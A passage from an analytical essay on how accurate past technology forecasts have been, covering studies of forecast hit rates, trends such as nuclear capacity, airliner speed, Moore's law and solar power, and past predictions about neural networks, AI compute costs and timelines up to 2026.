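Fewer than half of the 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener called "very likely" arrived, far fewer than they expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether they meant something weaker, but points to a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described those as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which allows for probabilities of up to 83%. The "very likely" innovations should therefore have had probabilities above 83%.

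About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. The judges gave top grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and bottom grades to the forecasts of human hibernation and digging mines with nuclear explosives. Albright thinks computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. The economist John Kay similarly thinks that someone who had extrapolated from the progress of 1966 would have expected far too much in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

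Kott and Perconti found the same split thirty years later. Forecasts about sensors, command systems and electronic warfare scored 87% on average, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 65%. This is encouraging for forecasts about AI hardware, but both studies mostly tested claims that a thing would exist by a certain year, which are easier to satisfy than claims that something will keep improving at a steady rate.

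### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the gap between 36% and 76% comes from the rules for dates. Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction. A forecast made in 1980 for 2000 was a hit if the event happened between 1994 and 2006, and a miss if it happened in 1990. Kott and Perconti counted any predicted technology that existed by 2020, however early it arrived. They also didn't require it to be widely used, so a system that had passed its final tests in one country was enough.

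The same 81 military forecasts score even higher under more lenient criteria. The success rate is 81% if every forecast with at least half marks counts as correct, and 89% if a forecast only has to name a direction in which research is still active and promising. The second test is so lenient that a forecast of human hibernation might pass it. Kott and Perconti were strict in one respect, because before scoring they removed the caveats that many of the original forecasts had, such as "if sufficient progress is made". They also left out vague statements, which are the most likely to cause disagreement between scorers.

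Mullins's results are the most useful for a forty-year question, because 260 of the forecasts looked more than 20 years ahead. Their hit rate was 36%, no lower than the 34% for ten-year forecasts, partly because the permitted error grows with the length of the forecast. A forty-year forecast could be twelve years off and still count as correct. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by the same research group, applied the same 30% rule to technology forecasts alone. According to Kott and Perconti, its hit rate was 38% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. The difference between 14% and 36% shows how much the hit rate depends on which documents the researchers choose.

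Mullins estimates that a random guess would be right 21% of the time and concludes that every forecasting method did better. The 21% figure is a reasonable benchmark, and the forecasts as a whole clearly beat it, but the conclusion about every method doesn't follow. Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and tested for strong evidence that it was worse. Expert panels were right in 10 of 58 forecasts, while guessing would have produced about 12 correct ones. That shortfall is too small to prove the experts worse than chance, but it doesn't show that they were better.

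Forecasts based on numerical trends did best in Mullins's study, with 48% right compared with 16% for expert opinion. This may not be strong support for extending curves, because half of the trend forecasts came from one United Nations report on the growth of cities, and nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single RAND study of 1964. Cities may be easier to predict than inventions. The RAND experts also predicted a few things that already existed, including a portable rocket weapon that sounds much like the bazooka of 1942. Fye and colleagues found experts best at predicting whether an event would happen and quantitative methods best at predicting when, which may also explain the difference, since a scoring rule based on dates favours quantitative methods.

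Mullins found that long-range forecasts were about as likely to be early as late, but could measure this only for the 236 of 423 forecasts whose events had happened. An event that never happens has no date, so the comparison left out the most over-optimistic forecasts. The finding could therefore mislead anyone who wants to know whether forecasters are too optimistic.

### Famous futurists

Arb Research searched 475 files of essays, books and interviews by the three science-fiction writers, about a third of their non-fiction. Clarke got 47% of his predictions right, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%. These rates leave out ambiguous predictions and near misses, and counting those as wrong lowers the combined rate from 44% to 37%. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave those the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

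Karnofsky considers this record "fine", mainly because many of the successes weren't obvious. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens, but he also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Arb rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from the common view of its time. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the hard predictions than on the rest, while Heinlein got one of his 17 hard ones right. Karnofsky admits there is no objective standard for a good score.

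Graders have disagreed widely about how accurate Kurzweil's predictions were. A widely repeated claim puts his accuracy at 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu graded the Wikipedia list cited in support of that claim and put the accuracy at 7%. Karnofsky mentions two other assessments, both of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were true as false, while false predictions for 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

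Luu thinks Kurzweil's predictions failed because he expected almost everything to grow exponentially and rounded the evidence up to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual gain would exceed a year. The actual gain was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Life expectancy had risen in a roughly straight line since 1950, and the rise was starting to slow.

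Luu also gave low scores to other futurists, including 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon, though he thought Dixon was much better than the rest on the big picture. He took them all from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and bold claims help people get onto such a list. For contrast, he picked from memory a few people he already believed were accurate, which he says introduces another bias. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's unlikely predictions, so a high score can mean very little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Karnofsky's sample is fairer because he chose writers who were famous for fiction, and their fame didn't depend on being right.

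*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so predicting little change isn't automatically safe. Specialists in a field did no better than anyone else.

### How little good evidence there is

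In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that past exercises teach little. Many forecasts are too vague to judge, and the facts needed to check even precise ones can be hard to find. In a study Muehlhauser commissioned, Mullins could check only 57% of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess. Old forecasts also rarely come with probabilities, and there is seldom a simple alternative method to compare them with. Muehlhauser commissioned the study after finding only a few systematic ones, all of which he thought had many of these problems, but its results were also hard to learn from.

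*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoids several of the problems, though its subject is politics. In 1988 and 1997, the researchers asked a total of 47 forecasters how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

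Each answer's score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On nuclear proliferation, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise made no real difference there. Errors grew on both subjects as forecasts looked further ahead, about two and a half times as fast on borders.

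The proliferation specialists were much better than chance even 25 years ahead. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports a score of 0.97 on those questions, which means that if we picked one country that went nuclear and one that didn't, the specialists would have given the first a higher probability about 97% of the time. Many of the questions may have been easy, according to the follow-up, and Tetlock and colleagues had deliberately chosen things that change slowly. Two-thirds of all the answers were exactly zero.

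A distant date alone therefore doesn't make forecasting hopeless. But training compute grows fivefold a year, so it is far from a slow-moving variable. Predicting whether neural networks will still be the main method of AI is closer to what these forecasters did, since both involve judging whether an existing state of affairs will change. But AI forecasters have no equivalent of the 20 or so countries whose records the specialists could compare.

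### Nuclear power and supersonic airliners

Following a few trends in detail reveals more than hit rates do about why some last and others stop. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have around 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. In 2000, the country's 104 reactors had a capacity of 98 gigawatts, about a tenth of the forecast.

The forecast assumed that growth would slow sharply, and it was still wrong by a factor of ten. Capacity had roughly tripled between 1970 and 1973, to about 23 gigawatts, whereas reaching 1,000 gigawatts by 2000 required growth of only 15% a year.

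Part of the error came from overestimating demand for electricity. Demand had been growing by about 7% a year, and at that rate it would have grown sixfold between 1973 and 2000. Instead it roughly doubled. That alone would have cut the need for new power stations to about a fifth, since demand grew by about 100% rather than 500%. The rest of the error came from the rising cost of nuclear plants. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 made matters worse, but orders had already collapsed by then.

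Airliner speeds had followed an even more regular trend. The DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at nearly 600. Another tripling over the next 22 years would have brought airliners to 1,800 miles an hour by 1980, the speed Boeing planned for its supersonic 2707. In the 1960s, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that there would be a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990.

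Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic 2707 in 1971, before the company had finished a prototype. Britain and France built 20 Concordes, of which 14 entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. Today's airliners are no faster than the 707. Concorde worked technically, but it used several times as much fuel per passenger as a large ordinary jet, and its sonic boom led the United States to ban civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. That left few routes where enough people would pay for the extra speed.

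### Moore's law and clock speed

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for ten years, raising the number from about 60 to 65,000. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and NVIDIA's H100 had 80 billion in 2022. The count doubled 25 times in 51 years, almost exactly Moore's revised rate, over a period five times as long as his first forecast.

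Some of this growth came from making chips larger, which can't continue because the H100 is already close to the largest chip that current machines can print in one piece. It has about 68 times the area of the 1971 chip, which accounts for six of the 25 doublings in transistor count. Transistor density has doubled more slowly, about every 2.7 years.

Luu says the trend was also regular because the chip industry treated the forecast as a target. As he recalls, the industry published a roadmap based on Moore's law, and companies raced to beat the roadmap. This helped the forecast come true in a way that wasn't possible for forecasts of life expectancy.

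Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose just as steadily at first. It went from 0.74 million in 1971 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling every 2.7 years. Intel had hoped to reach 10 billion with the Pentium 4 design but gave up at 3.8 billion. Another twenty years at the earlier rate would have brought clock speed to about 670 billion, but the fastest desktop processors of 2024 reached about 6 billion.

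The earlier growth had depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out in 1974. The power that a switching transistor needs is

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every length by a factor *k*, and the voltage with it.

1. C falls by a factor of *k*, and V² by *k*².
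2. A smaller transistor can switch faster, so f can rise by *k*.
3. Power per transistor therefore falls by *k*².
4. The same area now holds *k*² as many transistors, so the chip as a whole gives off no more heat than before.

So each generation of chips was faster and denser without running hotter. Around 2005 the voltage stopped falling, because at very low voltages a transistor no longer switches off properly and current leaks through it. With the voltage fixed, the lower capacitance and higher clock frequency cancel out, and each transistor uses as much power as before, so a chip with twice as many transistors gives off twice the heat.

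Chip makers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to do more operations at once. That suited neural networks well, since their calculations divide easily among thousands of small units. Ordinary programs gained much less because they often have to do one step after another.

Luu recalls that engineers widely expected this end and that undergraduate courses discussed it, at a time when Kurzweil was extrapolating the curve to project ever faster growth in computing. Nothing in the curve indicated the problem, but people who knew how voltage, heat and switching were connected could see it coming.

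### Solar power

Official forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power. In its main 2010 scenario, the International Energy Agency projected 180 gigawatts of solar panels worldwide by 2024. The world passed that level around the start of 2015 and had about 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The agency says its figures are scenarios based on stated policies, not forecasts, but governments and companies used them as forecasts. Later editions were also too low.

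At the end of 2010 the world had about 40 gigawatts. Reaching 180 in 2024 would have required adding an average of 10 gigawatts a year, less than the roughly 17 installed in 2010. The scenario therefore implied that a fast-growing industry would shrink and stay smaller for 14 years.

Extending the curve would have been more accurate than the official forecast. Capacity had grown about thirtyfold in the ten years to 2010, and the same rate until 2024 would have given about 5,000 gigawatts, which is two and a half times too high. The official figure was eleven times too low. For nuclear power in 1973, the official forecast was tenfold too high but still better than extending the growth of the previous three years, which would have given an absurd result.

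### What the lasting trends had in common

Transistor counts and solar power may have kept growing because both technologies are made of many small units, had a broad market, were far from physical limits, and had new methods to replace old ones that stopped producing gains. Such features are easy to find in hindsight, so each should be checked against the trends that stopped. The table lists clock speed separately from transistor counts because clock speed stalled while the number of transistors on the same chips kept growing.

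| Trend | Many small units | Broad market | Far from physical limits | New methods took over | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear capacity | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Airliner speed | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Transistors per chip | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Clock speed | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Solar capacity | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

A broad market explains little about how predictions turned out. Almost everybody buys electricity, yet nuclear power still fell short of predictions. Market size is also hard to judge in advance, because a technology's first customers can make its market look narrow. In 1965 the main customers for integrated circuits were the American armed forces and the space programme, and the first solar cells powered satellites.

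*Successive methods* fit transistors best, since manufacturers have changed the type of transistor and the way they print it several times. They don't fit solar power. Nearly all panels still use crystalline silicon, seventy years after the first practical cell, although many people expected thin-film panels to replace it. Silicon panels became cheaper because manufacturers improved the cells and the factories.

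*Distance from physical limits* explains why clock speeds stopped rising, but nuclear power stalled even though it had plenty of room to improve. Aircraft also had room to go faster, since military jets had already flown at three times the speed of sound in the 1960s. Room for improvement seems to be necessary for continued progress, but it is clearly not enough. It also matters which quantity has the limit. A simple silicon solar cell can turn at most about a third of sunlight into electricity, and good panels already reach well over half of that, but the price per watt had much further to fall.

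Small units give manufacturers more chances to learn. Two thousand gigawatts of solar capacity is roughly five billion panels, or 32 doublings from the first one. The 104 American reactors represent fewer than seven doublings, and the 20 Concordes fewer than five. If Wright's law holds, solar panels had far more opportunity to become cheap. A reactor can also take ten years to build, so its designers wait a long time to find out what went wrong. Clock speed is the exception, because it stopped rising even though chips were made by the billion.

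The combination of small units and room below the limits fits all five rows. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because four features make six possible pairs, and one of them could easily fit five cases by luck. The explanation is more credible because a forecaster could have known both features beforehand, at least roughly, and each has a mechanism behind it. The better scores for computing and electronics in Albright and in Kott and Perconti are also consistent with it, though they could reflect other things that are special about electronics.

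By this standard, the price of computation looks able to keep falling for some time. Companies make AI chips by the million, and conventional designs probably have room to improve until about 2040. After that, progress would stall, as it did for clock speed around 2005, unless a different kind of chip took over.

The chips used in the largest training runs are small units, but the sites, power stations and grid connections are becoming more like the nuclear programme. Each of these runs needs a bigger data centre than the last, and the biggest could soon need the output of several nuclear reactors. Companies will build only a few sites of that size, and will wait several years between deciding to build one and seeing the result.

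These cases are less useful for predicting whether the method behind a trend will last. Transistor counts kept rising while the methods behind them changed, whereas solar power grew for decades using the material it started with. Both trends lasted, so AI could also keep growing for a long time with neural networks or with something that replaces them.

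## How earlier predictions about neural networks turned out

Some people expected neural networks and other AI programs to match human beings within a few years, and others expected the approach to stop making progress. We can judge both groups by comparing what they predicted, and by what date, with what happened. If a prediction has no date, no one can show that it missed its deadline, so vague predictions of either kind deserve little credit.

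### Promises of thinking machines

In July 1958 the New York Times reported a demonstration by the US Navy, which paid for Rosenblatt's research. An IBM computer simulating a perceptron had learned, after fifty tries, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The Navy expected to build a physical perceptron in about a year for $100,000. It predicted that later perceptrons would call people by name, translate speech instantly and be conscious of their own existence.

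The table also includes forecasts by Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research, and by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who both based their dates on hardware.

| Source | Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1958 | A perceptron that can read and write | about 1959 | The machine of 1960 learned to recognise letters |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer is world chess champion | 1968 | 1997 |
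| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Not yet |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of AI is largely solved "within a generation" | about 1997 | Not by then |
| Attributed to Minsky, 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Not by then |
| Moravec, 1988 | $1,000 buys 10^13 operations a second | 2030 | about 2017 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | $1,000 buys 10^16 operations a second | about 2020 | Not yet |

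None of the five forecasts of ability came true by its deadline. Life magazine printed the 1970 remark, "three to eight years", but Minsky denied making it, so it is poor evidence about his judgement. His 1967 forecast, however, appears in his own book, and it was also wrong. Neither he nor Simon was forecasting neural networks in particular. Both worked mainly on programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, so their failures are better evidence about AI forecasts in general than about neural-network forecasts.

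The Navy's undated predictions did better. Neural networks learned to recognise faces and translate speech in the 2010s. The newspaper report was right about where the method could lead, but getting there took more than fifty years, longer than most people's careers.

Moravec estimated that matching a human brain takes 10^13 operations a second. A 2017 graphics card reached that speed for about $700, thirteen years earlier than he had predicted, but only on calculations that can be split into many parts and run in parallel. Kurzweil used a figure a thousand times higher. In 2020, $1,000 of graphics cards reached less than 1/200 of that speed in 32-bit arithmetic, a gap that would take 16 to 20 years to close at the measured rates of progress.

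Kurzweil also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. That may turn out about right. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's own bet on the question requires much longer interviews. If he wins it, the win will be weak evidence for his method, because he based the date on a hardware forecast that was wrong.

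### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the forecasters put it 15 to 25 years ahead. This was the most common answer both in old forecasts that had already failed and in recent ones. A date in that range is close enough to interest people, but the forecaster won't be embarrassed by it soon. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

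Their best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable forecasts, was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, traced it to a spreadsheet error in 2016, and both researchers agreed. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters into groups, people working on general AI expected it considerably sooner than other AI researchers did.

The collection also contains only statements that people chose to publish. People who think human-level AI is centuries away, or who have no idea when it will arrive, are less likely to name a year in print. So the cluster at 15 to 25 years is a good reason to be suspicious of published dates, but weaker evidence of what the whole field believed.

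### *Perceptrons* and the first ceiling

The first famous prediction of a ceiling came from Minsky and Seymour Papert. Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved that networks with a single trainable layer can't compute certain simple functions. The standard example is "exclusive or", which should output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ outputs 1 if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold θ, so it would have to satisfy four conditions:

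1. Both inputs are 0 and the output is 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
2. Only the first input is 1 and the output is 1, so *w*₁ > θ.
3. Only the second input is 1 and the output is 1, so *w*₂ > θ.
4. Both inputs are 1 and the output is 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ.

Conditions 2 and 3 give *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > θ, which contradicts condition 4. Training can't find suitable weights because none exist.

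Minsky and Papert's 1969 proof about perceptrons is still valid. In the same book, they separately predicted that extending perceptrons to several layers would probably be "sterile". They called this an intuitive judgement and asked for research to confirm or reject it. The 1986 backpropagation paper rejected it by showing that a network with one extra layer can easily learn "exclusive or". In the meantime, many readers had assumed that the proof about one network design applied to all of them.

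Research on neural networks shrank after 1969, and people often blame Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*, published that year. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of those involved, found in 1996 that funders had begun to favour symbolic AI before the book appeared. The wider cuts to AI funding in the 1970s had other causes too. In Britain they followed the mathematician James Lighthill's critical report on the whole field in 1973, and in the United States the military research agency came under pressure to pay only for work with a clear military use. AI had a second slump in the late 1980s, when the market for rule-based "expert systems" collapsed.

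These slumps help test the forty-to-fifty-year claim. A prediction in 1958 that neural networks would expand for the next fifty years would have been wrong, because they lost most of their support in the 1970s and were still a minority method in 2008. The same prediction made in 1986 for the next forty years would look excellent today, although it would have looked foolish for much of the 1990s and 2000s. The field has stopped growing for a decade or more at a time and later recovered.

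### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning might well be approaching a wall. He went further in March 2022 in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, which can improve without the model understanding more, and that progress would require combining neural networks with symbolic methods. ChatGPT came out eight months later and GPT-4 four months after that.

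He gave no date and no measure of success, so both sides have been able to claim they were right. He was wrong if the wall means that neural networks stop becoming more capable, since METR's time horizons have lengthened from minutes to many hours since GPT-4, and the ECI has kept rising. He has a much better case if it means that scale alone will not make these systems reliable. Models still state falsehoods with confidence, and the models Epoch AI tried on its own staff's work fell short. But the first meaning is the one the title conveys, and most readers understood it that way.

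His proposal for hybrid systems has partly come true. Many current systems use calculators, search engines and proof checkers, all of which follow explicit rules. Engineers have added these tools to large neural networks without replacing the networks, and the networks control when the tools are used. This arrangement is fairly different from the hybrid designs he had in mind.

### Two AI100 panels, five years apart

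The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a Stanford project that asks a panel of researchers to assess the field every five years. Seventeen people from universities and companies wrote its second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), which makes its forecast harder to dismiss than one critic's. One of the panel's standing questions was whether "building in how we think" works as an engineering strategy in the long run. Sutton had firmly answered that it does not.

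The panel answered that general methods such as deep learning were running into limits, including available computation and data, which were pushing researchers back towards specially designed components. "The recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end," they wrote. They thought further progress would probably need hand-coded methods as well as faster processors and bigger data.

The panel was right about the processors and the data but wrong about the main point, at least over the five years until the next report. Transformers, which the panel had described as the usual choice for language processing, came to dominate image generation, programming and much else. The forecast was hedged with "may", so it was not flatly false, but a reader in 2021 who took it seriously would have invested in the wrong thing.

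The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, appeared on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists its twelve main conclusions. The first is that scaling produced the main advances in generative AI since 2021. Another is that AI is already transforming fields that people had believed to be beyond its reach, including mathematics. In 2021 the panel still listed independent mathematical discoveries among the unsolved challenges.

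The new panel also predicts that scaling is now reaching its limits. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel's members think new high-quality data are running short and compute for leading models costs too much. They expect the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. Sara Hooker, who has argued that scaling is slowly dying, is one of the 12 members, and Toby Walsh served on both panels.

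This warning is narrower than the one that failed last time. In 2021 the panel doubted that the field would keep using the same method. The 2026 panel doubts only that one way of using neural networks can keep growing as it has, and everything it expects to follow could also be a neural network. Independent estimates of public text and of spending partly support the panel, though most of them leave several more years of growth. The claim that this approach "costs too much" is also a judgement about returns, since companies are still paying. The panel writes that AI "is not yet paying its way", which would be a reason for investors to stop, but they haven't yet.

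Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both add to demand for compute, so a move to reasoning does not mean that demand will fall. A better test for the 2031 panel will be whether the largest training runs have stopped growing.

Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, the chair of the 2026 panel, has also asked why the last forecast failed. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the announcement of a talk he gave in November, includes the question of why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. Lack of published evidence can't be the whole explanation, because Kaplan's scaling law and GPT-3 had both appeared more than a year before the 2021 report. That report's list of limits, which also included brittleness and a lack of meaning, described what existing systems lacked, and such a list is a poor guide to what larger systems will do.

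### Warnings that compute would become unaffordable

Other forecasters made no claim about what networks could learn and asked how long anyone could pay for them. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute in the largest AI experiments had been doubling every 3.5 months. It had grown 300,000-fold in the six years from AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image contest, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, an essay for AI Impacts, worked out when that would have to stop:

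1. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
2. AlphaGo Zero had cost roughly $10 million.
3. The richest technology companies could perhaps afford $20 billion, 2,000 times as much. They would reach that in about 3.5 to 4.5 years.
4. The US government could perhaps afford $200 billion, 1% of national output and about the share it had spent on the atomic bomb. That would take 5 to 6 years.
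5. Specialised chips that made computing another thousand times cheaper would add 3 or 4 years.

Carey calculated that the trend could continue for at most 3.5 to 10 years. His formula for the growth of costs contains a small error, and correcting it lowers the upper end to a little over nine years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had just told a committee of Congress that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware. Carey called that bold, since he thought private companies would no longer be able to sustain the trend by then.

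The next table starts from AlphaGo Zero's total of about 1.6×10^23 FLOP in October 2017 and compares the trend with leading models since then. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate.

| Model | Compute if the trend had held | Estimated compute | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, mid-2020 | 9×10^25 FLOP | 3×10^23 FLOP | 290 times |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 6×10^28 FLOP | 2×10^25 FLOP | 3,000 times |
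| Grok 4, July 2025 | 2×10^31 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP | 32,000 times |

Brockman's prediction was wrong by a factor of about three thousand. Carey's was right, but the trend broke long before anyone reached the budgets in his calculation. GPT-3 came nearly three years after AlphaGo Zero and used only about twice as much compute. Affordability limited how long the trend could last, but something else stopped it earlier, probably the time it takes to build clusters and persuade people to pay for them.

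Growth then slowed from nearly elevenfold a year to around fivefold. Carey had suggested that experiments might then grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, but budgets kept rising, so they grew much faster than that. Almost everything that has made neural networks famous with the public came after the trend broke. A forecaster who correctly predicted the end of that growth rate could therefore still have been wrong about AI by taking it to mean the end of progress.

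Carey also estimated the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years of childhood. His median figure is equivalent to about 6×10^26 FLOP. The old trend would have reached that by early 2022, but Grok 4 came close to it in 2025. He said this much compute should produce an adult's abilities only if the algorithm learned as efficiently as a person does, and Grok 4's evidently didn't. The brain's estimated compute has been no better a guide to when human-level AI would arrive than it was for Moravec.

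Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made a similar case in January 2022 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They calculated that if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, a single training run would cost more than US GDP within a few years. They concluded that the next decade of AI could not rely on more compute alone. They were right that the trend was unsustainable, but it had already ended. Their conclusion has also held up reasonably well, because better data and methods have contributed a good deal, though compute has also grown more than a thousandfold since GPT-3.

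Neil Thompson and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They compared accuracy with computing power in about a thousand papers and found that halving the error in image recognition had taken about 500 times as much computing power. They projected that reducing the error on ImageNet, the standard collection of test images, to 5% would cost around $100 billion. In their IEEE Spectrum article, they estimated that the error would reach 5% in 2025 if the trend continued.

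Nobody has spent that sum on recognising photographs, and the best published error rates stopped at about 9%. This is weak evidence about the prediction, because at least about 6% of the test labels are wrong, so even a perfect system would score badly, and because researchers moved on to other tasks. The paper also warned more generally that progress along existing lines was quickly becoming unaffordable, and that either methods would become much more efficient or progress would slow. Methods did become more efficient, and budgets also rose. The paper's cost curve was roughly right, but it seems to have greatly underestimated how much companies would pay.

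### Cotra's projections to 2100

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed long-range forecast of all these inputs. She used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She then projected budgets, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency to 2100 to see when a developer could reach that amount of compute.

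Her best guess was about a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be attainable by 2050. Only the first few years of her projections can be checked so far, and some have been much more accurate than others. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared her inputs with forecasts from a tournament held from June to October 2022. The participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, mostly about world affairs. The third column of the table shows how their forecasts differed from hers.

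| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | Much cheaper | About $0.5 billion (Grok 4) |
| Computation per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | Fewer operations per dollar | Doubles every 2 to 2.5 years |
| Compute needed for a fixed result | Halves every 2 to 3 years | Falls faster | Halves about every 8 months |

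Her spending forecast was twice the actual figure, which is good for a quantity that multiplied many times over in those five years. Her hardware forecast was about right, although she had considered it the most likely to be "knowably mistaken". In 2022 she added that large companies pay a third to a half as much for computing as she had assumed.

Cotra's big error was in forecasting algorithmic progress, the component she said she had thought about least. In image recognition, the compute needed to reach a given performance had been measured to halve every 16 months. She lengthened that halving time because she expected slower progress on a general task than on a narrow test. Her rates would make training three to six times more efficient over five years, while Ho's original estimate for language models, threefold a year, implies a gain of more than 200-fold. The comparison isn't exact,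 because Cotra was forecasting the training of transformative AI, but she seems to have adjusted the halving time in the wrong direction.

The superforecasters had two more years of information than Cotra and were forecasting 2024 rather than 2025, but Hadshar noted that estimates from 2023 already showed their forecasts of spending and hardware to be inaccurate. Their good record in geopolitics didn't carry over to a field where the main quantities multiply several times a year, though they did better than Cotra on algorithms. When Hadshar put their numbers into Cotra's model, the chance of having enough compute for transformative AI was 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The superforecasters themselves expected it even later.

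In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She deserves credit for revising it openly, but moving it ten years closer after two years shows that the forecast was never precise to within a decade. Nobody can yet say whether either date is right.

### Forecasts made since 2025

More recent forecasts have mostly been too slow as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Mainly the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen. Todd counts his own March 2025 forecasts among those that were too slow. He isn't a neutral judge, because he had argued then that general AI by 2030 was a serious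 possibility. Progress was also unusually fast over those 18 months, which would make almost any cautious forecast look too slow.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, erred the other way. In it, AI automates its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its writers, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. That error is small compared with Simon's or the Navy's, but the scenario's boldest predictions, about 2027, have yet to be tested. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect slower growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to hold progress back, unless AI takes over enough of the research to compensate.

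## What researchers and forecasters expect now

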